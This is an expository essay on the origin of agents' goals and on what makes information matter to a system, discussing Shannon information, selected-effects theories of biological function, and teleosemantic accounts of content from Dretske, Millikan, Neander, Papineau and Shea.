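# Where an agent's goals come from, and what makes information matter to it

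## What has to be explained about information and goals

Philosophers of biology and mind use the word "agent" for a system that acts towards goals. The least controversial examples are living things, which depend on information. A bird has to find the food it hid last autumn, and a bacterium has to tell water with more nutrients from water with fewer. Many writers also think that information matters to a system only if it can serve one of the system's goals. Biologists, physicists and philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of where goals come from.

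A stone warms in sunlight and cools in shade, so its temperature is a fair guide to whether the sun is shining on it. A bacterium has receptor proteins that bind sugar molecules, and their state is a fair guide to whether the sugar concentration around the cell is rising. The two correlations may be equally strong, but the bacterium uses its receptors to steer towards food, while the stone does nothing with its temperature. It is surprisingly hard to say what this difference is, partly because the standard measure of information does not reflect it.

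### How much information a correlation carries

That measure comes from the engineering of telegraph and telephone lines. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, and asked how accurately a noisy line could reproduce the selection at the far end. He deliberately left out meaning, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, pointed out that a message full of meaning and one that is nonsense can therefore carry the same amount of information.

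Shannon's starting point was entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each of its values x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all of them are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

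I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows Y.

Suppose that the sugar concentration around the bacterium rises half of the time and falls the other half, so that H(X) is 1 bit, and that the receptor matches the true trend 90 per cent of the time in either case. Someone who could read the receptor would still be left with an uncertainty of

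−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

and the receptor therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the sugar. This may look low for a sensor that is right nine times in ten. Shannon explained the reason with a line that garbles one symbol in a hundred: the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, so the line loses 0.081 bits per symbol and not 0.01. A line that garbled half of its symbols would still deliver the other half correctly, but the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

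Suppose the stone lies in the sun half the time, and its temperature matches the light 90 per cent of the time.

| Probability | Bacterium | Stone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | sugar rising, receptor state "rising" | sun, stone warm |
| 0.05 | sugar rising, receptor state "falling" | sun, stone cool |
| 0.05 | sugar falling, receptor state "rising" | shade, stone warm |
| 0.45 | sugar falling, receptor state "falling" | shade, stone cool |

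Mutual information depends only on the left-hand column, so it comes to 0.53 bits for the stone as well.

When biologists call something a signal, they usually mean more than that it correlates with something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) illustrates the difference with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A call can carry information about a snake, but nobody would say that the snake carries information about the call, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. A call can also be false, if no snake is coming. And relatively few things are signals, while almost any physical system correlates with something. For example, a tree's rings correlate with its age, which is useful to botanists but not to the tree.

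Some theorists think this contrast is exaggerated. The same entry cites Mann, who argued in 2020 that Shannon's approach already provides a theory of meaning, and several others who add causal or evolutionary facts to the statistics. But the stone and the bacterium have the same probability table, so no calculation from that table alone can distinguish them. The difference must lie elsewhere, for instance in what each system does with its state.

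### Formal and functional information

In *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?*, van Hateren (2014) distinguishes formal from functional information. Formal information depends only on correlations. An analyst can compute it for any system, but van Hateren holds that it plays no causal role in the system apart from the analysis. Information is functional "when it is expected to serve a genuine goal for the ...". The stone and the bacterium have the same amount of formal information, but van Hateren would say that only the bacterium has functional information.

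The word "expected" allows for failure on particular occasions, so a microbe's DNA counts as functional because it helps the microbe on average. The word "goal" is more important, because without a goal there is nothing for the information to help achieve, and the definition reduces to correlation. Functional information therefore cannot explain goals. It would be circular to argue that the bacterium has a goal because it uses functional information, since the information counts as functional only if the bacterium already has a goal.

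Whether information is functional seems to depend on the agent's goals, and not only on whether the information steers its behaviour. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) imagine a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and then swims away from it. Its receptor could carry the same 0.53 bits as a normal one, and those bits steer the cell, but they make it more likely to starve.

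Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the term semantic information for the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. In one of their examples, food is in one of two places and a system knows which. The system also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Its mutual information with the environment is 1,001 bits, but only one bit matters to its survival, and the total does not identify which one.

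"Functional information" also has an older meaning, quite different from van Hateren's. *Living is information processing* (2012) explains that Szostak defined it in 2003 as −log₂ of the probability that a random sequence will encode a molecule that does a given job better than some chosen standard. This measures how rare the working sequences are. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) still uses the term this way, reporting 1.34 bits for the co-factor sequences that keep a simulated cell viable, which means that roughly two in five of the 160 candidates do so. Szostak's quantity can't substitute for van Hateren's, because a sequence can be rare in this sense without any system having a use for it.

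### Genuine, as-if and derived goals

Van Hateren's definition requires a *genuine* goal because people attribute goals very freely. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Reaching the bottom is only an as-if goal, an outcome towards which a process tends and which an observer may choose to describe as a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts how the philosopher Ernest Nagel counted a system as goal-directed if it can reach the endpoint by different routes and keeps on course when something disturbs it. The marble meets both conditions, so Nagel had to add a further, rather obscure one to exclude it.

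A thermostat is different, since someone does want the room at 20 degrees. But that goal is the owner's, and the thermostat has it only because the owner set it. If the owner turns the dial to 15, the goal changes, and no fact about the thermostat makes the new setting better or worse for it. This is a derived goal, a term modeled on John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality (intentionality is the property of being about something). 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) illustrates the distinction with the Chinese characters for "horse" in Google Translate. The characters are about horses in a sense, but on Searle's view only minds have aboutness that comes from their own activity.

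Kolchinsky and Wolpert object in a similar way to theories in economics and statistics that assign a system a goal, such as maximum utility, and then count any information that helps reach it as meaningful. They argue that such information is meaningful to the scientist who supplied the goal, not to the system.

A genuine goal belongs to the system itself and doesn't depend on anyone else's description or purpose. A person who sets out to write an article is about as clear a case as there is. Okasha mentions two people who dissent even here: the ethologist David McFarland, who held that the goal-directedness of human action is a delusion, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sees no sharp line between genuine and as-if cases.

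The hard cases lie between a writer, who has goals, and a rolling marble, which has none. A bacterium swims towards sugar whether or not anyone is watching, but so does the marble roll, so motion alone does not settle whether an endpoint is a goal independently of an observer. Van Hateren puts the tendency of organisms to reach high fitness through natural selection in the same class as the tendency of excited systems to fall back to lower energy states, and looks for genuine goals elsewhere.

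### Function, goal and content

Three notions are easily confused in this debate. One is function, which is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. Not every useful effect is a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) gives the example of noses, which support glasses, though that is not their biological function.

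A goal is the endpoint of an activity, and when the activity is the behaviour of a whole organism, the goal is also the organism's. For example, reaching a warmer place is the goal of a swallow's migration, and can also be described as the swallow's goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

Content is what a signal or a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the thought that blossoms are forming, which is about blossoms forming rather than about the sun shining or about nothing. A part can have a function without having content, as a heart does, since it is for pumping blood but isn't about anything.

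A behaviour's function can differ from its goal, as it does in freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, which can be shown by moving artificial lamps, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely avoiding predators, but he accepts the main point that the function may be something that merely accompanies the goal. If a signal inside the animal tracks the light, it might be about brightness, depth or danger, and neither the goal nor the function determines which without some additional theory.

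### Why error matters

In the table above, the receptor fails to match the sugar in 10 per cent of cases, and the stone fails to match the light just as often. It is natural to call the receptor's mismatch an error, but a stone that is still warm after the sun has gone in has not made one.

Mutual information cannot capture this, because the mismatches are part of the correlation. A receptor that was wrong nine times in ten would also carry 0.53 bits. The philosopher Fred Dretske noticed the same gap in a stricter notion he called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state can indicate that something is so only if it is so, so misindication is impossible. The entry also describes Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat. If beliefs of that type were about whatever causes them, her belief would be about cats or small foxes, and it would be true.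 In a passage that Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, Dretske says that only a system that can get things wrong has, when it gets them right, "something approximating meaning".

An agent can also fail to reach its goal, whereas a marble that lodges against a crumb halfway down the bowl has not failed at anything. A salmon may swim back to the stream where it hatched and find that the stream has dried up. Reaching the stream was still its goal, and it may have failed even though its organs all worked properly and its senses guided it accurately. Conversely, a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, whatever the animal is pursuing.

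So a theory of goals or of content has to supply a standard that things can fall short of, and correlation does not contain one. For functions, not everyone agrees that such a standard is necessary. The philosopher Robert Cummins defines a part's function by its actual contribution to what the larger system can do, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he accepts the result that a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood simply lacks that function. Most of those who want to explain meaning regard this as too high a price. They have looked for the standard in different places:

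- On the selection view, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them, and the theories known as teleosemantics derive the content of signals from functions of this sort.
- Van Hateren holds that a genuine goal requires more than selection, namely an internal estimate that an organism makes of its own fitness and that influences how much its offspring vary.
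- On the self-maintenance view, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert share, a system that actively keeps itself in existence has its own continuation as a goal, whatever its history.
- On the design view, a thing can get its goal from the purposes of whoever made it or uses it.
- On the observer view, which Okasha treats as a serious option for much of biology, people project goals onto processes that remind them of their own deliberate action.

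## The view that natural selection supplies goals

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that we can tell the two effects apart by asking why hearts are there. They are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. This picks out the right effect, but the explanation is odd, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, complained that Wright's "because" needed analysis as much as "function" did.

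Many philosophers of biology think goals should be analyzed in terms of natural selection. One of them, Justin Garson, uses the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, those zebras left more offspring than zebras without stripes, and this is part of the reason striped zebras exist today. The explanation relies on past effects, since a zebra cannot have stripes because of flies they will deter in the future. It also applies to the population. Garson doubts that selection explains why any one zebra has stripes, which he attributes to the genes it inherited and how it developed.

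### Which effects count as functions

*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) is an influential statement of the theory. Neander defines a part's function as whatever parts of the same type did to increase the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, provided that this caused selection to favour the genotype behind the part. (Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction.) The proviso excludes accidental benefits. Doctors listen to heart sounds to diagnose disease, so the thumping probably saves lives, but selection did not favour hearts for that reason.

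William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616 without knowing about natural selection, so a theory that defines function by natural selection can hardly describe what everyone has always meant by the word. Neander took the theory to describe what present-day biologists mean. Garson treats it as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O, which was true before anyone knew chemistry.

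The view had to be amended to account for vestigial traits. Selection favoured forelimbs for flight in the ancestors of emus and penguins, but nobody thinks that an emu's wings or a penguin's flippers are still for flying. In the 1990s, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith dealt with this by counting only recent selection towards what a trait is for, an amendment known as the "modern history" view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental content. Recent selection can maintain a trait without changing it, as it does when carriers of an occasional harmful mutation leave fewer offspring.

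Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, pointed out that a trait may have persisted without recent selection for the effect regarded as its function, either because no variants arose or because selection favoured it for some other effect. He proposed that a trait which selection once favoured for an effect can keep its function by continuing to be useful. That seems sensible, though it makes the theory slightly less historical, because whether a trait has a function can now depend partly on its present usefulness.

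### How a part can fail at its function

The theory's main attraction is that it allows for malfunction. A part gets its function from its history, so it can have a function even when its present condition keeps it from performing that function. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock, which depends on how the rock formed. In tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements, the muscular system is malfunctioning because it cannot do what it evolved to do. A less welcome consequence is that a thing with no history has no functions. Critics press this objection with the case of Swampman, an imagined replica of a person that comes together by chance.

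Philosophers often call this notion of function "normative", which can be misleading. Those who build theories of content on it usually mean only that a trait can malfunction. If someone's kidney is failing, it doesn't follow that anybody ought to do anything about it without a further premise, such as that the person's health matters. The norm is supposed to be a plain fact about history, so nobody has to derive an "ought" from an "is".

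This norm is not statistical either. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a wading bird, mimic females. Selection can maintain a trait this rare, and Garson holds that these males' unusual features have functions. A theory that equated malfunction with being atypical would have to count those features as malfunctioning.

### Cummins's alternative

Cummins thinks this approach begins with the wrong question. In his view, functions explain how a system does something, not why its parts are there. To explain how an assembly line makes its product, for example, we list what each worker or machine can do and how the tasks fit together. A worker's function is whatever the worker can do that helps explain how the line does this. More exactly, a part of a system has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of one of the system's capacities, if the part can do F and the analysis adequately explains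 that capacity partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

Cummins also argues against explaining a part's presence by its function. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small organ that expels the water constantly seeping into the cell. Some marine protozoans have one too, although water tends to seep out of their cells. He reasons that the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both, so the explanation cannot be that the vacuole expels excess water. A protozoan has a vacuole because of the genetic plan it inherits. Mutations alter such plans whether or not the changes are useful, and selection can only remove the bad plans.

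Garson's version of the theory avoids much of this because it uses functions to explain why a trait is present in a population, and Cummins accepts that selection can explain why protozoans with vacuoles exist. *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (Garson and Papineau 2019) recounts a stronger reply from Neander. A complex organ such as the eye evolves in stages, and later improvements can build on an early stage only after selection has made that stage common. Selection therefore helps to build eyes as well as preserve them. The marine vacuoles are less of a problem for defenders of the modern history view, who can say that the vacuoles have lost their old function.

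The two accounts may be partly compatible. Garson accepts that biologists also use a "minimal" notion of function, on which the function of a kneecap is the movement it permits. A crushed kneecap no longer permits the movement, but it has not malfunctioned in this sense. The minimal notion is not much help with goals, though, because Cummins's functions are relative to whichever capacity an investigator wants to explain. Someone who wanted to explain the noise of the circulatory system could point to the heart's ability to beat at different rates. Cummins excludes noise-making as a function only because the analysis would be too trivial to be worth giving, and he admits that this is a matter of degree.

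### Selection within a lifetime

Animals can have goals that their ancestors lacked. People want microwave ovens, for example, and rats learn to press levers. Functions that came only from the selection of genes could not account for such goals, so several philosophers have extended the idea of selection. Ruth Millikan included the spread of cultural items, David Papineau included learning, and Fred Dretske appealed to states that an animal recruits through conditioning.

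In a simplified example from Garson and Papineau, a rat enters an unfamiliar environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat tries a red thing and gets food, then tries a blue thing and gets nothing. As a result, its brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the one from the "blue" neuron. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving connection has acquired the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding is what led the brain to keep it.

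Proponents of this view support it with research on dopamine. An unexpected reward makes certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine. One plausible hypothesis is that the dopamine strengthens only the connections involved in the rewarded behaviour. The details of dopamine's link to reinforcement are less certain than its link to surprise.

Neural connections do not have offspring, so Neander's definition does not cover them. On the generalised version that Garson defends, a trait's function is whatever it did that led it to reproduce more than its rivals in the same population, or simply to outlast them, which he calls differential retention. Even this version does not cover all learning. When a dog learns that a bell precedes food, the connection forms because two groups of neurons were active together, regardless of the connection's effects. For such cases, Garson and Papineau turn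 to what Millikan calls a derived function, which a new trait gets from the evolved mechanism that produced it. (Derived functions are unrelated to derived goals, which come from designers and users.) If a chameleon's skin turns a shade of yellow that no chameleon has been before, the colour still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* argues that every selected-effects theory needs functions of this kind, and that they can account for what an animal acquires in its lifetime.

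An obvious objection to the generalised version is that it covers too much. Justine Kingsbury gave the example of rocks on a beach. Soft rocks erode and hard ones remain, so hardness has caused the differential retention of rocks, but withstanding erosion is not a function of a rock's hardness. Garson answered that the rocks are not a population, since the erosion of one has no effect on the others. Critics then gave examples of rocks that do affect one another, such as Peter Schulte's example of rocks that smash together as they roll down a mountain. Garson concedes that answering Schulte's criticism requires a substantive revision of his theory.

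Going back to reproduction would not solve the problem. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions, yet a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned. So both versions need a further restriction.

### From a trait's function to an agent's goal

Functions belong to parts and traits, but the goals in question belong to whole agents. Papineau's account of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is the most direct attempt to explain such goals in terms of functions. A desire is a state inside an agent, so it can have a function as a heart can, and it also determines what the agent is trying to bring about. Papineau holds that bringing this about is the desire's function, so a desire is for whatever effect past selection favoured it for producing. Evolution may have selected the desire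 because the effect raised our ancestors' fitness, or learning may have selected it because the effect rewarded the individual.

Most desires have more than one effect that played some part in their selection. The desire for food, for example, makes someone reach for a plate, eat, absorb nutrients and, on average, leave more descendants. In a 1998 paper, Papineau proposed looking for the desire's "specific function", which is the immediate effect it has at the lowest level of analysis at which the desire still appears as a single component. Absorbing nutrients and leaving more descendants come too late in the chain to qualify. It is controversial whether this rule always leaves exactly one effect, and a version of the same indeterminacy problem arises for theories of what signals mean.

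Other critics have looked for desires that do not fit at all:

- John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. The desire is entirely new, so neither evolution nor learning can have favoured it for its effects.
- Some people want to kill themselves. Doing so has never rewarded anyone or raised anyone's fitness in a way that could explain the desire.
- Someone may want tomorrow to be sunny, or want the past to have been different, and no desire can bring about either.

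Papineau could reply that desires are made of concepts. Once evolution and learning have given content to some basic desires and beliefs, the concepts in them have content too, and people can recombine these concepts freely, much as they can understand a sentence that nobody has said before. John's desire then needs no history of its own, as long as his concepts of burying, phones and trees have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply would have to be worked out in detail to be fully convincing.

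It seems particularly hard to explain what makes John's state a desire. Recombination explains how he can think about a buried phone, but he could equally expect the phone to be buried, or fear it. On the original account, to want something was to have a state whose function was to produce it. A defender could say that the capacity to form desires has the general function of bringing about whatever the desires are about, and that each new desire gets a derived function from it, like the chameleon's yellow. That would explain John's desire. It might even explain a desire for suicide, though the defender would have to say that a mechanism that evolved because it aided survival and reproduction can give a desire the function of ending a life. But it can't explain desires about the weather or the past, which desires can't affect, so those cases need a different account of what makes a state a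 desire.

The account also does not cover bacteria, which presumably have no desires. A bacterium's receptors and swimming machinery have selected functions, and together they take it to sugar. These functions may or may not be enough to make reaching sugar the bacterium's own goal.

### Does selection yield only as-if goals?

*Active causation and the origin of meaning* (van Hateren, 2013) argues that natural selection is not enough to supply goals. In its model of basic Darwinian evolution, a population contains several hereditary types of organism. Over one lifetime, the number of each type is multiplied by its fitness, the average number of offspring. If one type has a constant fitness of 1.1 and another 0.9, then after ten lifetimes the first will have grown to about 2.6 times its original number and the second will have shrunk to about a third. In the full model, fitness falls as the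 population grows and food or space becomes scarce, and it also depends on how well a type matches a changing environment.

The population becomes well adapted, but no term in the calculation represents a target. These organisms suit their present surroundings because their traits worked in earlier ones and some features of the environment change slowly. Van Hateren concludes that the process and the adaptations it produces are goal-directed only in the as-if sense. He adds that people who regard survival as a genuine goal of organisms tacitly assume that existing is better than not existing, a value judgement that does not apply to ordinary physical systems.

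Selectionists can agree with much of this. Selection has no goal, but that does not show that its products have none, just as evolution cannot see but has produced eyes. Selectionists also don't need the value judgement, because their norms are descriptive. If the theory is right, hearts are for pumping whether or not it is good that hearts exist. Garson insists that functions are also independent of anyone's mind, values or research interests. This makes the bacterium's sugar a better candidate for a goal than the bottom of the marble's bowl, because a history of selection singles out some effects from others without an observer.

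A genuine goal must also belong to the system itself, as well as being independent of observers, and the clay crystals are a serious difficulty for this second requirement. If they can undergo selection, they have the kind of history that is supposed to give a system goals, yet hardly anyone would say that a crystal has goals. Garson excludes such cases because biologists do not attribute proper functions to crystals or rocks. That is a reasonable way to define a term that biologists use, but it cannot settle the dispute with van Hateren, who thinks that even the goals people see in organisms shaped by basic selection are only apparent. He proposes keeping selection and adding an internal estimate of fitness.

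Van Hateren's argument therefore seems to succeed against the claim that a history of selection is enough to give something a goal. It is much weaker against the claim that selection supplies a standard by which a part can fail, and the theory of functions needed only this second claim.

### Do organisms aim at fitness?

If organisms get goals from selection, the obvious candidate for their overall goal is fitness, since that is what selection favours. But Okasha notes that people who study animal cognition count behaviour as goal-directed only if it results from a mental representation of the goal. By that standard, fitness is almost never an organism's goal, because bacteria have no idea of fitness and few people plan their lives around it.

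Biologists often write as if evolved organisms were agents with goals. *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same title, gives the example of a cactus whose spines protect it from herbivores. Biologists may treat the cactus as an agent that wants to survive and grows spines as a strategy. Okasha thinks that treating evolved organisms this way can be well founded, but that treating selection itself this way, as though evolution were trying to achieve something, often leads to confusion.

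Even organisms must meet a condition that Okasha calls unity of purpose, which is that their traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. This condition fails in some flowering plants, where genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile. Sterility helps those genes to spread, so it makes sense to describe it as their goal but not as the plant's. Okasha also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. The mathematical results that appear to show this rest on restrictive assumptions, so biologists have to find out case by case whether a given organism behaves like a fitness-maximiser.

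Wilson thinks the condition is too strict as stated. Most organisms probably carry some genes that work against the rest, and human beings are agents despite a great deal of inner conflict. If unity comes in degrees, it is harder to say when a plant stops being one agent and becomes several. Gardner (2019) defends talk of agents on practical grounds. Logical problems that defeat most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals, and evolutionary biologists are more likely to notice interesting patterns if they can think this way. This is a good reason for biologists to keep talking about agents, but it does not show that fitness is a goal of the cactus.

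A selectionist can keep the theory without treating fitness as a goal. Fitness explains why selection favoured the desire for food, but the desire is for food. On this version, an organism has many particular goals, which can conflict with its fitness or with each other. Garson discusses the brain's reward system, which may have the evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex. In someone addicted to cocaine, learning may have given the same system the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of food and sex. Garson regards such conflicts as an interesting implication of his theory, not a problem for it. He may be right about functions, since a part can have two. But the theory doesn't determine which of the two is the addicted person's own goal, because each has a history of selection and nothing in those histories ranks one above the other.

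## How selected functions are said to give signals their meaning

Proponents of teleosemantics hope that if selection provides a standard by which a heart can fail, it also provides one by which a signal can be false. The simplest theory of meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, has no such standard, as the case of Joan and the fox showed. Under that theory, every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the signal's meaning, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

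### Dretske and the function of indicating

Dretske's notion of indication does not allow for error either. A state indicates a condition only if, given certain background conditions, the condition has a probability of one whenever the state occurs. A receptor that matches the sugar 90 per cent of the time therefore indicates rising sugar only if all its mismatches occur when the background conditions fail. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. A state misrepresents when it has this function but fails to perform it.

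Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because a doorbell's function is to indicate that. People give doorbells their function, but Dretske suggested that biological needs create similar functions without anyone's help. Learning can also create them. As Stich summarises the account, conditioning can make an internal state cause a movement because the state indicates some feature of the world, and indicating that feature then becomes the state's function.

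Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this using ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with magnetic north and so direct the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This is an error if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do next to a bar magnet. The history of selection fits both descriptions, because the magnetosomes indicated the sediment *by* indicating the field.

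This is the problem of distal content, and it affects more than bacteria. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not the light coming from it or the activity of their retina, although all three are links in the same causal chain. Adding a second sense would not solve the problem, because if the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, their state could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light".

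To solve this, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer things could replace it as what the signal means. Philosophers disagree about whether this would work, and the requirement seems to imply that innate senses cannot misrepresent anything. Dretske appears to have later dropped it as a general requirement.

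### Millikan and what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's solution depends on how a signal is used. On her theory, every signal passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Diving helps them only if there is danger at about that place and time, and otherwise it wastes energy. So a splash at place *l* and time *t* means danger at *l* and *t*. Millikan calls this sort of systematic correspondence a mapping rule.

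The honeybee's waggle dance follows a richer rule, in which the length and direction of the waggle run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and a change in the dance corresponds to a change in the location. This rule gives a meaning even to a dance that no bee has performed before. Such a dance has a derived function, like the chameleon's new shade of yellow. Its function is to guide bees to the place the rule matches to it.

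The mapping rule comes from the explanation that covers most past successes. Bees might follow a mistaken dance and still find nectar because some happened to be along the way, or because a strong wind blew them towards it. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, even imagines the owner of a bee trap carrying them to a good site. These accidents don't change what the dance means, even if similar ones once helped the bees' ancestors, so the dance is still false.

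The standard test case for these theories is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, usually flies. The producer of the signal is the frog's visual system, and the consumer is the mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue. The consumer's function is to provide the frog with food, since that is how such mechanisms helped the frog's ancestors. They normally did so when there was food where the tongue struck. Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food here, now", so it is false if the frog snaps at a shadow.

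A fly does the frog little good without oxygen or gravity, so critics have asked why the frog's signal does not also mean that there is enough oxygen. Millikan answers that no producer varies its signals with these conditions. Bees need clean air and the absence of bee-eaters, but their dances do not vary systematically with either. Critics have also argued that the frog's signal would have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow standing by", because infected flies and hungry crows prevent the benefit. Millikan similarly replies that the frog's eye receives nothing that carries such detailed information. This reply is less convincing for infection. The frog's eye can detect nutritional value only through the small dark shape, and if most flies are healthy, that shape is evidence of healthy food too.

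*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives a general formula. Suppose a consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B will bring about E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a separate alarm call for eagles, and Papineau supposes, without claiming that it is true, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls. The monkeys look up when they hear the call, which helps them only if there is an eagle. The call therefore means "eagle" even if nearly all calls are false alarms. Selection can favour a signal that is usually false because missing an eagle can be fatal, while looking up needlessly does little harm.

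A common objection is that evolution rewards success, not truth. Some evidence suggests that most mentally healthy people overestimate their social standing, which may be useful because it encourages them to be enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief may have two functions. It may well boost confidence when it is false, but it also guides people towards what they want, and for that it has to be true. Someone who overestimates their popularity and so enters a popularity contest to win $100 will probably not get the money.

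### Neander and what the detector responds to

Karen Neander thought Millikan's theory gives the wrong answer about the frog. Vision scientists generally hold that an animal represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is nutritious. Neander therefore proposed that, roughly, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system was selected for responding to by producing that state.

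Selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things, because these were nutritious often enough. It could not have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never been sensitive to that. So the signal means "something small, dark and moving". This also resolves the cases of the infected fly and the crow, because neither affects what the frog's eye responds to.

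The system also responds to light reflected from the object, so Neander added a condition to exclude the light from what the signal represents. Selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Even with this condition, Neander's theory does not count Dretske's bacteria as being in error when a bar magnet misdirects them. A lack of oxygen does not move a magnet, so the magnetosomes could at most represent the direction of the field. On Millikan's theory, the bacteria are in error, because they need to get away from oxygen.

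The two theories also disagree about when a frog is mistaken. On Neander's theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud has correctly represented it as small, dark and moving, but a frog with a damaged thalamus misrepresents what it sees when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Papineau thinks this allows too little error, because a healthy animal can also be wrong when its surroundings are unhelpful. Neander's theory does seem to allow some mistakes of this kind, such as seeing red in a colour-contrast illusion. Todd Ganson has raised the further difficulty that people judge distance from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it.

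### Shea's robust and stabilised outcomes

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory does not require a clean division between producers and consumers, which is an advantage for anything as interconnected as a brain. He looks for systems that bring about some outcome *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the outcome is not robust, but if the plant also closes them when the light changes, the outcome is minimally robust. Some process must also have *stabilised* the outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or the outcome's own contribution to the system's survival.

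The parts that produce the outcome must have *exploitable relations* to the world. A part may correlate with something outside, or the relations among several parts may correspond to relations among things outside, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground.

The frog probably meets these conditions. It catches prey in many positions, selection has stabilised this behaviour, and the visual signal correlates with where the prey is. Like Millikan's and Papineau's accounts, Shea's determines what a state represents by what explains a successful outcome, so it may share their difficulty with meanings that are too specific.

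### The indeterminacy problem

Fodor thought that teleosemantics gives us no way to choose between such answers. Suppose, unrealistically, that the flies in the frog's pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. A frog that benefits from snapping at flies then benefits equally from snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe its detector either way. If the signal's meaning depended on which description we chose, it would not be a natural fact about the frog.

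The problem remains even if the properties sometimes occur separately, because selection acts on whole chains of effects. Neander gave the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. The frog's detector likewise helped it catch small dark things, get nutrients from them and eventually reproduce, and the signal could be about any of these stages.

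Papineau tries to stop the chain as he does for desires, by looking only at a part's specific function. The frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught a flying insect. If the frog then fails to swallow or digest the insect, some other system may be responsible. Papineau concludes that the signal means "flying insect", although he earlier thought its meaning was indeterminate. His rule seems to pick out the right stage, but a caught insect is also a small thing and a nutritious thing, and the rule does not obviously determine which of these the signal means.

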